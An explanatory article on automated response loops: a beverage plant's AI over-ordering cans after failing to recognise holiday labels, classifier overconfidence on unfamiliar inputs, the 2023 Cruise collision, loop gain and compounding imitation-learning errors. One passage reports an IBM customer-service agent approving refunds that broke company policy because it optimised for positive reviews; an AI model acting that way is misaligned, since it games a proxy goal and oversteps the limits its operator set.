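# Automated responses to model outputs: how unfamiliar inputs turn consistent actions into harm

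## What an automated response loop is

An automated response loop is a system that repeatedly measures a situation, interprets the measurement with a model and acts on the interpretation. Each action changes the situation that the system measures next. Companies use such loops to reorder stock, adjust chemical plants and sell financial positions, and a self-driving car runs one many times a second. Some loops use a learned model, which engineers fitted to data, and others use handwritten rules. Either kind can apply its logic correctly and still make matters worse in a situation its makers did not prepare it for.

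In one recent case, a beverage manufacturer put new holiday labels on its cans, and its AI system did not recognise them. The system treated the labels as an error signal and kept triggering new production orders. The company ended up with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. CNBC reported the case on 1 March 2026 in an article on the risks of AI in companies, which Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale* relayed to Romanian readers.

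The story's only source is John Bruggeman, chief information security officer at a different company, the technology firm CBTS, and the manufacturer is unnamed. The retellings give no date, no cost and no description of the software beyond the word "AI". Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a short summary that credits the CNBC article to Barbara Booth, mentions the overproduced cans but gives no number. The retellings also disagree about who used the phrase "silent failure at scale". The Ledger Signal's *AI's 'Silent Failure' Problem* (2026) attributes it to Alfredo Hickman of Obsidian Security, while Știrile ProTV and Market Realist's *Expert warns AI's biggest issue isn't the mass layoffs* (2026) both attribute it to Noe Ramos, who runs AI operations at the software company Agiloft. An anecdote this thinly sourced can illustrate a mechanism, but it isn't evidence of how often the mechanism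 does damage.

### The five parts of the loop

Bruggeman's account, as relayed, leaves out the machinery between the label and the order. The following is one plausible reconstruction, with the five parts that every automated response loop has:

1. Measurement: a camera or scanner on the production line captures the label of each can.
2. Model: software turns the image into a statement about the situation, such as "a saleable can of this product" or "an error".
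3. Decision rule: a rule ties each statement to a response. One that would produce the reported behaviour is "if saleable cans fall short of the target, order more".
4. Action: the production order goes out, and no person has to approve it.
5. Changed situation: the plant fills more cans, and they pass the same camera.

The fifth part makes this a loop. The new cans presumably carried the same holiday label, so each order produced more of the input the software was misreading, and the apparent shortage never ended.

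In many systems an engineer can point to each part separately, but a learned model can merge the second and third. A neural network trained to turn a camera image directly into a steering angle contains no written rule and perhaps no readable statement about the road, though something inside it must still perform the functions of both.

### Advice and action, open and closed loops

Most AI in supply chains does not place orders on its own. According to a report hosted by NABCA, an American association for alcohol regulators, developers design most of these models to support decisions. The software highlights a pattern or recommends a change, and a person validates it. If the beverage system had worked this way, its output would have been a request for a planner to review. A planner who knew about the holiday labels or had seen the pallets in the warehouse would probably have turned it down.

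Some arrangements fall in between. According to Știrile ProTV, Ramos wants companies to move from having people "in the loop", where they check every output, to having them "on the loop", where they watch trends and look for anomalies. For a single order, the second arrangement counts as action, because the order goes out first and a person may notice it only later, if at all.

Whether a loop is open or closed is a separate matter from who carries out the response. A lawn sprinkler on a timer is an open loop: it runs at six in the morning even in the rain, because nothing measures the soil. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room that it has just heated. (So does a planner who approves orders by hand and then checks the stock, which is why advice can be part of a closed loop too.)

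Engineers close loops because feedback corrects mistakes. If the heater is weaker than its designer assumed, the room stays cold and the thermostat keeps the heat on for longer. But the correction depends on an accurate measurement. A thermostat mounted in a cold draught will make the house very hot, because its reading never reaches the target however long the heater runs. On the reconstruction above, the can line had the same problem, because the software checked the results of its orders through the label reader that had caused the mistake. A system that placed one order a week on a fixed schedule, without measuring the result, would have made far fewer cans.

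### Training coverage and unfamiliar inputs

If the label reader was a learned model, the system probably handled the old label but failed on the new one because of the model's training coverage, which is the range of situations that the training data represent well enough for the model to be reliable. An unfamiliar input is one outside that range. The technical literature calls such inputs "out-of-distribution" because statisticians treat the training examples as draws from one probability distribution and the new input as a draw from another.

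Because the definition says "well enough", an input can appear in the training data and still lie outside training coverage. Suppose engineers trained a label reader on a million photographs of the standard can and a dozen of last year's holiday edition. The model may learn very little from a dozen photographs, so the holiday can may lie outside coverage. A combination of familiar features can also fall outside coverage, for example if the training data included many red labels and many dimly lit scenes but never a red label in dim light.

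Training coverage also has little to do with what people find strange. A shopper who sees a snowman on a can of a familiar cola still knows what is inside and would not think of the situation as new. Such inputs are hard to plan for partly because the people who introduce them often have no reason to suspect anything unusual.

Hand-written rules have no training data, but they can have a similar gap in coverage. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) traces the role of software in general in accidents to two sources. One is incomplete or wrong assumptions about how the controlled system behaves or what the software has to do. The other is a state of the system or its surroundings that the software does not handle. A label code missing from a product list would be an unhandled state. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the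 beverage system used a learned model, a product list or some mixture.

Leveson also observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its environment, and she separates planned changes from unplanned ones. The holiday labels were surely planned, since somebody at the manufacturer must have designed them, approved them and had them printed. Companies in hazardous industries have procedures for working out what a planned change will affect, but Leveson complains that they too often skip these procedures or apply them loosely. Unlike a sudden market panic, a new label leaves time to run such a procedure, so the can case looks avoidable.

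### Actions that fit a false belief

Leveson proposes treating safety as a problem of control. She argues that looking for the part that broke, as safety engineers traditionally did, misses a growing share of accidents, including those in which every component works as designed. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), centres on a controller, which can be a person or a program. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its representation of the current state of whatever it controls. Feedback updates the process model.

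A human operator's process model is a mental picture of the plant, while a program's may be a few variables, such as the pressure in a tank or the number of saleable cans. A stored number that determines what a program does next counts as a "belief" in this sense, which does not require awareness.

The process model is easy to confuse with a learned model. In the can case, a learned model would be the lasting mechanism that turns a photograph of a label into "error". The process model would hold the resulting entry, "error", until that entry changed. In a loop with a learned model, the learned model supplies the contents of the process model, and a decision rule downstream usually has no other information about the world.

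An action is internally consistent if it is correct given what the system believes, whether or not the belief is true. The test is whether the action would make sense if the belief were true. The system at the beverage plant wrongly believed that the plant was short of saleable cans. Placing another production order was internally consistent because it would have been the right response to a real shortage.

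According to lecture notes on STAMP from MIT OpenCourseWare, accidents "often" occur when the process model is incorrect, but "often" is not a count. Leveson makes the stronger and broader claim that most software-related losses today result from errors in the requirements, meaning what the designers asked the software to do. She cites her own 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, and a 1992 study by Lutz. Both predate the wide use of learned models in industry, so they support the general point about software much better than they support any figure for the systems now in use.

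Internal consistency makes these errors harder to notice, because a line that keeps filling orders appears to be working. Ramos told CNBC that, because nothing crashes, it can take time for anyone to realise that something is wrong, and meanwhile small errors compound over weeks or months.

### Where the boundaries lie

Four other kinds of fault could have left the same surplus in the warehouse. A component can break, as when a counter jams and stops registering cans. A programmer can make a coding error, such as a reversed comparison that makes the software order more when stock is high, so the action contradicts a correct belief. An attacker can print a misleading label to create a false belief. Or the people in charge can choose a bad goal, in which case every belief in the system may be true.

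Știrile ProTV relays an example of a bad goal from the same CNBC article. IBM found a customer-service agent (an AI program that carries out tasks by itself) approving refunds that broke company policy. Earlier approvals had brought in positive reviews, and the agent had begun to optimise for reviews instead of following the policy. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent had its facts wrong, since refunds did earn good reviews. A better sensor or a wider set of training examples would not have helped, because the fault lay in the agent's goal.

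The Ledger Signal attributes to Hickman the remark that AI systems do "exactly what you told them to do, not just what you meant", which blurs this difference. The remark describes the refund agent well but not the case of the cans. The beverage company presumably did mean its software to order more when cans ran short, but the cans had not run short.

In practice the categories overlap. The jammed counter is a broken component, but if the software accepts its reading without checking it, every later action is consistent with that false reading. An attack can work in the same way, since a label outside training coverage has the same effect on the software whether a marketing department or a saboteur printed it, though the defence differs. Coding errors are awkward in a different way, because a learned model contains no line of code that makes it treat snowmen as errors, so nobody can find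 and correct one. One could still fault the engineers for leaving holiday labels out of the training photographs, which would probably count as a requirements error in Leveson's framework.

The can case is close to one of these boundaries. As reported, the software registered an error on the holiday can rather than mistaking it for another product, which is roughly what one would want from software given an unfamiliar input. The damage came from the step that turned the error into an order. If the rule had been to stop the line and call a supervisor, the same misreading would have caused a delay of a few minutes. So it is fair to blame the decision rule as well as the belief, but the published details are too sparse to divide the blame between them.

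How a failure is classified also depends on whose beliefs are being examined. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies Leveson's ideas to AI and separates flaws in the control algorithm (the procedure for choosing an action) from flaws in the process model (the controller's beliefs about what it controls). It notes that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. One of its examples, an AI system whose goals differ from those its designer intended, appears under failures of the process model. This is because the controller in the paper's diagram is a human and the AI is part of what the human controls, so the false belief is the human's belief about the AI.

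Barrett and colleagues leave automated AI controllers out of their detailed analysis, so their classification does not transfer directly to a loop like the one on the can line, though the observation behind it still applies. Managers formed a second, slower loop around the software's loop, because they watched the software and could have stopped it. As long as they assumed that its orders reflected a real need for cans, their process model was wrong too.

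## How an unfamiliar input becomes a confident action

### A fixed list of classes

Suppose the label reader at the beverage plant was a classifier, a learned model that assigns each input to one class on a fixed list. The real system may have worked differently, but a classifier is the easiest kind of model to follow from input to action. Suppose also that its classes were "regular", "diet" and "error", the last for torn or misprinted labels. The model then had to assign a photograph of a holiday can to one of these three, because the list had no class for a snowman or for "none of these".

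The classifier first computes a score for each class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes and $e$ is about 2.718. People usually read the largest share as the model's confidence in its answer.

Say the holiday can scores 2 for "regular", 1 for "diet" and 5 for "error". Raising $e$ to these powers gives 7.4, 2.7 and 148.4, which add up to 158.5. The share for "error" is 148.4 divided by 158.5, or 93.6%. "Regular" gets 4.7% and "diet" 1.7%.

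The 93.6% reflects only how far the score for "error" exceeds the other two, though a planner might take it as strong evidence of a damaged label. Lowering all three scores by 100 points would not change the shares. Softmax can express doubt between the listed classes, since three equal scores would give each class a third. But ordinary training adjusts the scores only on the training photographs, and nothing in it makes the scores more equal for a can unlike any in those photographs. Adding a fourth class called "other" may help, but engineers then need example photographs for it, and next year's label may not look like those either.

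### Confidence far from the training data

In a common family of neural networks, the class scores grow more uneven as inputs get stranger, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every class score changes linearly with the input.

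The proof takes almost any input, which to the network is a list of numbers, and multiplies it by a growing factor. Because there are finitely many regions and none has dents, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, so the class with the fastest-growing score keeps getting further ahead, and softmax turns that lead into a share approaching 100%. If the holiday can's scores of 2, 1 and 5 grew in proportion to the factor, doubling the input would raise the share for "error" from 93.6% to 99.7%, and tripling it would give 99.99%. The theorem requires only that no two classes' scores have identical slopes, which is almost always true of a trained network.

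The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so an image can't be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and aeroplanes. On new photographs of the same kind, the network's confidence in its top class averaged 95%. On photographs of house numbers, which fit none of the ten classes, the average was 80%, and on smoothed random noise it was 83%. When they scaled up noise images and then clipped the pixels back into the valid range, its confidence exceeded 95% on nearly all of them.

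Confidence fell on the house numbers, but 80% is still high for an object that isn't on the list. This overconfidence is a problem with this type of network rather than with classifiers in general. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, an older design in which scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, give every class a nearly equal share when an input is far from the training data.

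### Stated confidence in current models

Large language models contain components other than ReLU layers, so the theorem does not settle how they behave. Researchers often test them by asking for an answer and the probability that it is right. The model generates this probability as text, rather than it being a softmax output, and it is sometimes quite accurate.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and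 a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models, so a newer model is not always a safer choice. (The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of self-knowledge.)

Some questions had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models gave about 25% confidence on these, which was, if anything, too low. So models are not always overconfident about unknowns. But these questions were plainly unanswerable, whereas an unfamiliar input in an automated loop often looks like an ordinary one.

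Results are much worse on problems that look solvable but aren't. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The researchers removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model gave the other 87 an average chance of 61.7% and resolved nine of them, or 10.3%. It did do better on conjectures it had rated higher, resolving three of the eight rated between 80% and 89% and two of the 42 rated in the fifties.

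On one narrow task, even that ranking disappeared. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on attributing text by the author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence also differed a lot between models, so a confidence score mainly indicated which model had produced it. An engineer who finds that a cut-off of "90% sure" works well for one model can't assume it will work for another, or for the same model on a new task.

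### Numbers outside the range

Many loops use a regression model, which outputs a quantity, such as next week's demand, instead of a class. The simplest regression models give no estimate of confidence with that quantity.

Suppose a drinks company fits a model to sales on days between 5 and 30 °C. The model forecasts 1,400 cans for a 30-degree day and 40 more for each extra degree, so it forecasts 1,880 for a day of 42 °C. People might buy that many, or they might stay at home and the shops might close early. The training data can't show which, but the ordering software receives the 1,880 in the same format as every other forecast. A ReLU network also eventually extrapolates in a straight line outside its data, for the reason that Hein and colleagues describe. A model built from decision trees would typically repeat its forecast for the hottest days in the data, which is safer if demand levels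 off but too low if demand rises sharply.

Some models give a margin of error, say 100 cans either way. But if engineers calculated that margin from past errors on days between 5 and 30 °C, it may be far too narrow at 42 °C.

An object's unusual structure can also cause forecasting errors. In April 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled driving software in 300 vehicles because, according to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023), it could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles such as buses and tractor-trailers. Such an error could come from too little training data, but it could also come from software that treats an articulated bus as one rigid block. That software will misjudge the bus's path no matter how many buses are in the data.

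### Why the best-looking action is often overrated

The ordering rule at the can plant responded to only one estimate. Other systems, including many planning and trading programs, estimate the value of a large number of possible actions and carry out the one with the highest estimate. Choosing this way introduces another error, which decision theorists call the optimiser's curse.

If ten actions are each worth 100, and a model's estimates of their values are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 20, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 131. The system picks the action with that estimate and gets 100. With a hundred actions, the highest estimate will average about 150, and the chosen action will still be worth 100. So considering more actions can increase the overestimate, even though no single estimate is biased.

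Unfamiliar situations make this worse because the model's errors are usually larger there. Suppose the training data covers half the possible actions, and the model's errors are small for those and large for the rest. The highest estimate will usually belong to an action the data doesn't cover, so the search leads the system towards the actions the model estimates least accurately.

*Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes learned controllers as "exploiting" the inaccuracies of their models in this way, though the word implies no intention. In one example, the controller of a simulated hopping robot had a limit on how far it could stray from its training data. With a loose limit, the robot fell over because the controller chose movements that the model wrongly predicted would work. With a very tight limit, it stood still. With a moderate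 limit, it hopped towards its target. A controller sometimes has to stray from the data to get anything done, so forbidding it altogether is not much of a solution.

Selection may also explain part of the gap that Khaitan and colleagues found. Their list contained only conjectures that the model had rated at 50% or more, so conjectures rated too high by chance were more likely to be included. Nobody tested conjectures with lower ratings, so we cannot separate this effect from general overconfidence.

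### Thresholds and false events

A loop often uses a threshold to turn an estimate into an action. Suppose the rule at the can plant was "if the share for 'error' exceeds 90%, order 10,000 replacement cans". The holiday can, at 93.6%, would trigger the whole order. A share of 89% would trigger nothing, while shares of 91% and 99.9% would trigger orders of the same size, even though 91% leaves much more doubt.

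A better rule would take the costs into account. If a replacement order gains the company $1,000 when the labels really are damaged and loses it $19,000 when they aren't, ordering pays only when the chance of damage is above 95%, so 93.6% would not be enough. But this calculation works only if about 94 in 100 labels with that share really are damaged, and there is little reason to expect that for unfamiliar inputs. Raising the threshold doesn't reliably help either. In the CIFAR-10 test by Hein and colleagues, a cut-off low enough to accept 95% of ordinary photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. Because a confidence threshold alone is so poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs, researchers have developed special methods for recognising them.

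Thresholds are still hard to avoid, because some actions can't be scaled to match confidence. A company can order fewer cans when it is less sure, but a car has to either pull over or keep driving.

An input can be misleading before it reaches a learned model, and handwritten rules are just as vulnerable to this problem. If a warehouse's data feed fails overnight and the database stores the missing stock count as zero, a reordering rule will order stock as if the warehouse were empty. A level sensor that sticks at 40% while a tank is filling can cause the controller to keep the pump running.

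A new category can have a similar effect. If the company sells its holiday cans under a new product code, sales under the old code will drop, and a forecasting model that receives only those sales may predict a collapse in demand during the busiest week of the year. The company would then have too few cans instead of too many. A simple check for impossible values would miss all of these faults, because an empty warehouse, a tank at 40% and a fall in sales are all possible.

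### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. The fullest public account is an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. It includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired and that relied on Cruise's data.

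The vehicle used learned models, including a deep-learning model that predicted how people and other vehicles would move. Cruise redacted much of the description of the vehicle's collision response, so it is not publicly known how much of that response came from handwritten rules.

The pedestrian had entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. Exponent reconstructed what followed, counting in seconds from the moment when the Cruise car hit her:

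| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane. |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane, with the car about 21.5 feet short of the point of impact. |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. |
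| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again and reaches up to 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest. |

The first impact and the dragging need separate explanations. Exponent calculates that the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed, to avoid her completely, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical of the software. Its predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, he points out, but the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path. There is no such disagreement about the dragging,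 since Exponent itself concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

The car drove on because its collision software misidentified where the car had hit her. The software located impacts using the object's last tracked position. Just before impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, had a clear view only of the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. This put her tracked position beside the car instead of in front of it, so the software registered a side impact. The prescribed response to a side impact was an "outermost lane stop", which means pulling over to the edge of the road, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

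A second error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but the software's map mislabeled the edge of that lane. In Leveson's terms, the process model falsely recorded that the car had hit something with its side and that it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

The software stopped identifying the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before impact, but Exponent rules this out as a cause of the dragging. The collision software's cautious default worked as intended. It treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, so it responded to an unidentified object as it would to a person.

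The misreading explains why the software selected the response for a side impact, but not why that response involved driving away from a collision with a person. There was some reason to pull over, since a car standing in traffic can cause a second crash, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews. But the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and it was already pulling over when remote staff connected, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that the software had recent evidence of a pedestrian who had probably been struck and had then vanished from tracking, and that the car should not have moved again without at least a remote operator's intervention.

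The pullover matched what the software prescribed for a side impact, but it is doubtful that pulling over would have been right even after a real side impact, because someone hit by the side of a car may be lying next to its rear wheels. Either a correct reading of the impact or a rule to stay put after hitting a person would probably have prevented the dragging. Exponent names the misreading as the root cause, which is a fair account of that evening. The rule seems more important for the design of the next system, because sensors will be blocked in other ways and maps will contain other mistakes.

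Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 units of the driving software. Cruise stated that the car would have remained stationary with an update to the collision detection subsystem, but didn't specify whether the update changed how the software interpreted the impact or how it responded. The company spent about three weeks checking whether the problem could recur, partly, it said, because the circumstances were so rare. That suggests, but doesn't prove, that the software's training didn't cover a person lying low in front of the car. More lidar data of such scenes might not have helped much, since the car itself blocked the lidar's view. However, a wide-angle camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

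The software briefly detected her legs under the car but never identified them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made the left rear wheel move differently from the others. The system that monitors the vehicle for malfunctions responded to this mismatch, and the car stopped. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

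## How feedback enlarges a wrong response

The Cruise car misidentified the collision and so made one wrong manoeuvre, which ended within seconds when the car stopped. Most automated response loops keep running, so one mistake can lead to others. Whether the mistakes fade or grow depends mainly on the loop gain. This is the size of a deviation after one pass round the loop divided by its size before.

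### Loop gain

A hypothetical shop's software follows a fixed rule that bases each week's order partly on the previous week's order. One week, a typing error adds 100 cans to the order. The software treats the larger order as a sign of higher demand, so the next order is also too large, though perhaps by less. With a loop gain of 0.5, the excess is 100 cans in the first week, 50 in the second and 25 in the third. Nobody buys the extra cans, so they pile up in the storeroom.

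If the first deviation is $d$ and the loop gain is $g$, the pile eventually reaches

$$S = d + gd + g^2d + g^3d + \dots$$

Multiplying every term by $g$ gives the same sum without its first term. Subtracting one from the other therefore leaves only $d$:

$$S - gS = d, \quad \text{so} \quad S = \frac{d}{1-g}$$

This holds when $g$ lies between 0 and 1, because the terms shrink towards zero. A gain of 0.5 turns the 100 cans into 200, and a gain of 0.9 turns them into 1,000. At a gain of exactly 1, every order is 100 cans too large, so the total grows without limit. At a gain above 1, the excess grows each week. After a year, the storeroom would hold just under 1,000 surplus cans at a gain of 0.9, 5,200 at a gain of 1 and about 141,000 at a gain of 1.1.

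A gain slightly below 1 is more dangerous than it looks because the harm builds up slowly. After five weeks at a gain of 0.9, only 410 of the eventual 1,000 cans have appeared, whereas at 0.5 nearly all of the 200 have. The total is also very sensitive to small changes in a gain this high. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 adds 22 cans, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds another 1,000. A loop that has worked tolerably for years can therefore run away after a modest change in its surroundings, for example if a supplier's software starts reacting to the same orders.

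### A warehouse with a faulty count

A second invented example is closer to the reported can case. Each day, a fixed rule compares the stock that the system recognises with a target and orders the difference, which arrives the same day. Let $r$ be the share of the stock that the system recognises, which might depend on a learned label reader. Then

$$\text{stock next day} = \text{stock} + (\text{target} - r \times \text{stock}) - \text{sales}$$

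With a target of 100,000 cans and sales of 10,000 a day, this becomes

$$\text{stock next day} = (1 - r) \times \text{stock} + 90{,}000$$

Every day, a share $1 - r$ of the old stock carries over and 90,000 cans are added. This is the same sum as before with a gain of $1 - r$, so the stock settles at 90,000 divided by $r$. If the system recognises every can ($r = 1$), the stock settles at 90,000, which is a day's sales below the target because the order doesn't allow for the sales still to come.

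| Share recognised (r) | Loop gain (1 − r) | What the stock does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | settles at 90,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | settles at 180,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | settles at 900,000 |
| 0 | 1 | rises by 90,000 a day |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | settles at 60,000 after shrinking swings |
| 2 | −1 | swings by the same amount for ever |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | swings 20% more widely each day |

When only a tenth of the cans are recognisable, the warehouse ends up with 900,000 cans. The system then recognises 90,000 and orders 10,000 a day. Customers buy the same number, so a manager who compared daily orders with daily sales would find nothing wrong.

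At $r = 0$ the system orders 100,000 cans every day however many the warehouse holds, so the stock rises in a straight line without limit. The stock level has no effect on orders, so this growth is not positive feedback, in which a surplus causes a larger surplus.

Feedback is positive only if a surplus raises the next order. That would happen if the software mistook every holiday can for a damaged one and ordered a replacement for it each day, on top of the usual 100,000. In the equation, $r$ would be −1 and the gain 2. Starting from 90,000 cans, the stock would reach 1.35 million in three days, compared with 360,000 in the blind loop. Each extra day before someone noticed the fault would add more cans than all the earlier days combined, instead of the constant 90,000 in the blind loop. Engineers call this a sign reversal because a response that should shrink a deviation enlarges it, as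 when someone wires a thermostat so that it heats the house when the house is already warm. The published accounts of the can case are consistent with either loop.

Recovery would take far longer than the failure lasted. Nine days without a working label reader would take the stock from 90,000 to 900,000 cans. Once the reader was repaired, the software would stop ordering immediately, but customers would still buy only 10,000 cans a day, so the surplus would take 81 days to sell.

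### Overreaction and delay

A loop can also correct too strongly. Suppose two cameras count some of the same pallets, so that the system recognises more cans than there are. At $r = 1.5$, a surplus of 1,000 cans becomes a shortage of 500 the next day, then a surplus of 250, and the swings die out. At $r = 2$ the swings stay the same size. At $r = 2.2$ they grow, from a surplus of 1,000 to a shortage of 1,200 and then a surplus of 1,440. By the tenth day the formula gives a negative order, which no factory can fill, so in practice the swings would stop growing around then. An accurate count leads to the same swings if the ordering rule orders 2.2 cans for every missing can.

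Delay turns a sensible response into an excessive one. Suppose the count is accurate and the software orders exactly one extra can for each missing can, but the figures reach it two days late. A surplus of 1,000 cans appears. For two days the software orders the usual amount, because its figures predate the surplus. It then cuts an order by 1,000, which removes the surplus, but the old figures still show it, so the software also cuts the next two orders by 1,000 each. By the fifth day there is a shortage of 2,000 cans, which leads to a surplus of 4,000 by the tenth day and then a shortage of 7,000 by the fourteenth.

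Each of those orders was internally consistent, since it was the right response to the stock in the software's records. One remedy is to order fewer cans for each missing can. With no delay, the loop is stable as long as the software orders fewer than 2 cans per missing can. A one-day delay lowers that limit to 1, and a two-day delay lowers it to about 0.62. The other remedy is to have the software track the orders it has placed since the last count, so that it doesn't correct the same surplus three times.

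### How a model's own actions take it outside its training coverage

The warehouse system misread the same share of cans no matter how many there were. In a loop with a learned model, a wrong action can also make the next reading less reliable, because it may lead to a situation the training data don't cover. Researchers have studied this mostly in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy what an expert (a person or a program) does in each state. Good experts rarely get into trouble, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover.

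Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell published an upper limit on the resulting damage in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it and offer a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a model departs from the expert's choice in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, and a run has $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Then the model's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most $\varepsilon T^2$. Roughly, the model has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, each with probability $\varepsilon$. That mistake may lead it into unfamiliar states, where it may get all the remaining steps, at most $T$, wrong.

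With an error rate of 0.1% and a run of 100 steps, a model whose mistakes had no after-effects would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average. The bound on the extra cost is 10. Doubling the length of the run doubles the first figure to 0.2 and quadruples the second to 40. The bound describes the worst case, and many tasks stay well below it, but some come close. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous answer, after being trained with the correct previous answer. His formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps.

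The remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In the first round, the expert performs the task and a model trains on the recording. In the next round, the model performs the task and the expert gives the right action for every state the model reached. A new model trains on these answers and the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. Over time, the data include more of the situations that the model's mistakes produce.

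Under its conditions, DAgger limits the extra cost to about $u\varepsilon T$, plus a term that doesn't grow with the length of the run. Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the figures above, the limit is 0.1 instead of 10 if $u$ is 1, and 0.5 if $u$ is 5. But if the model can't recover from a mistake, such as driving a car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and $\varepsilon$ is now the model's error rate on the enlarged collection of states, which may be harder to keep at 0.1%.

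Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. The model chose a steering angle five times a second from a small image of the track. A model trained only to copy a human driver's laps didn't improve with more laps, because most of the laps looked alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger and about 1,000 new images per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. The game put fallen karts back in the middle of the track, so $u$ was probably small. In *Super Mario Bros.*, plain copying often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further back and the recordings never showed what to do right next to one.

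In a factory, DAgger would mean letting a half-trained model act while someone competent judges every decision. That is easy in a simulator but could be dangerous in a chemical plant. It also adds training data only for situations that arise during the rounds, so rounds completed in October would not cover a label that the company first prints in December.

An easier approach is to disturb the expert on purpose, so that the recordings contain some recoveries. Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, tried this on a simulated cart that must swing up a pole and balance it. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on recordings of a conventional controller. The trained model succeeded with 86% of test systems like those in its training data when small random disturbances had pushed the controller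 around during the balancing phase, compared with 5% when the recordings had no disturbances.

### Errors in continuous actions

The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound is based on counting mistakes, which works when the model picks an action from a list, such as "order" or "don't order". But a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a model will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. A strict count would treat almost every step as a mistake, even if the model was only a hundredth of a degree off. For steering, we instead need to measure how small errors in the angle add up, which can be much faster than $T^2$.

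*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs a family of control problems in which errors compound. For any learning method of a certain kind, at least one problem in the family makes the error in operation grow at least in proportion to $1.05^H$ times the achievable training error, where $H$ is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200, although the guaranteed growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smoothly the model's actions vary with the state.

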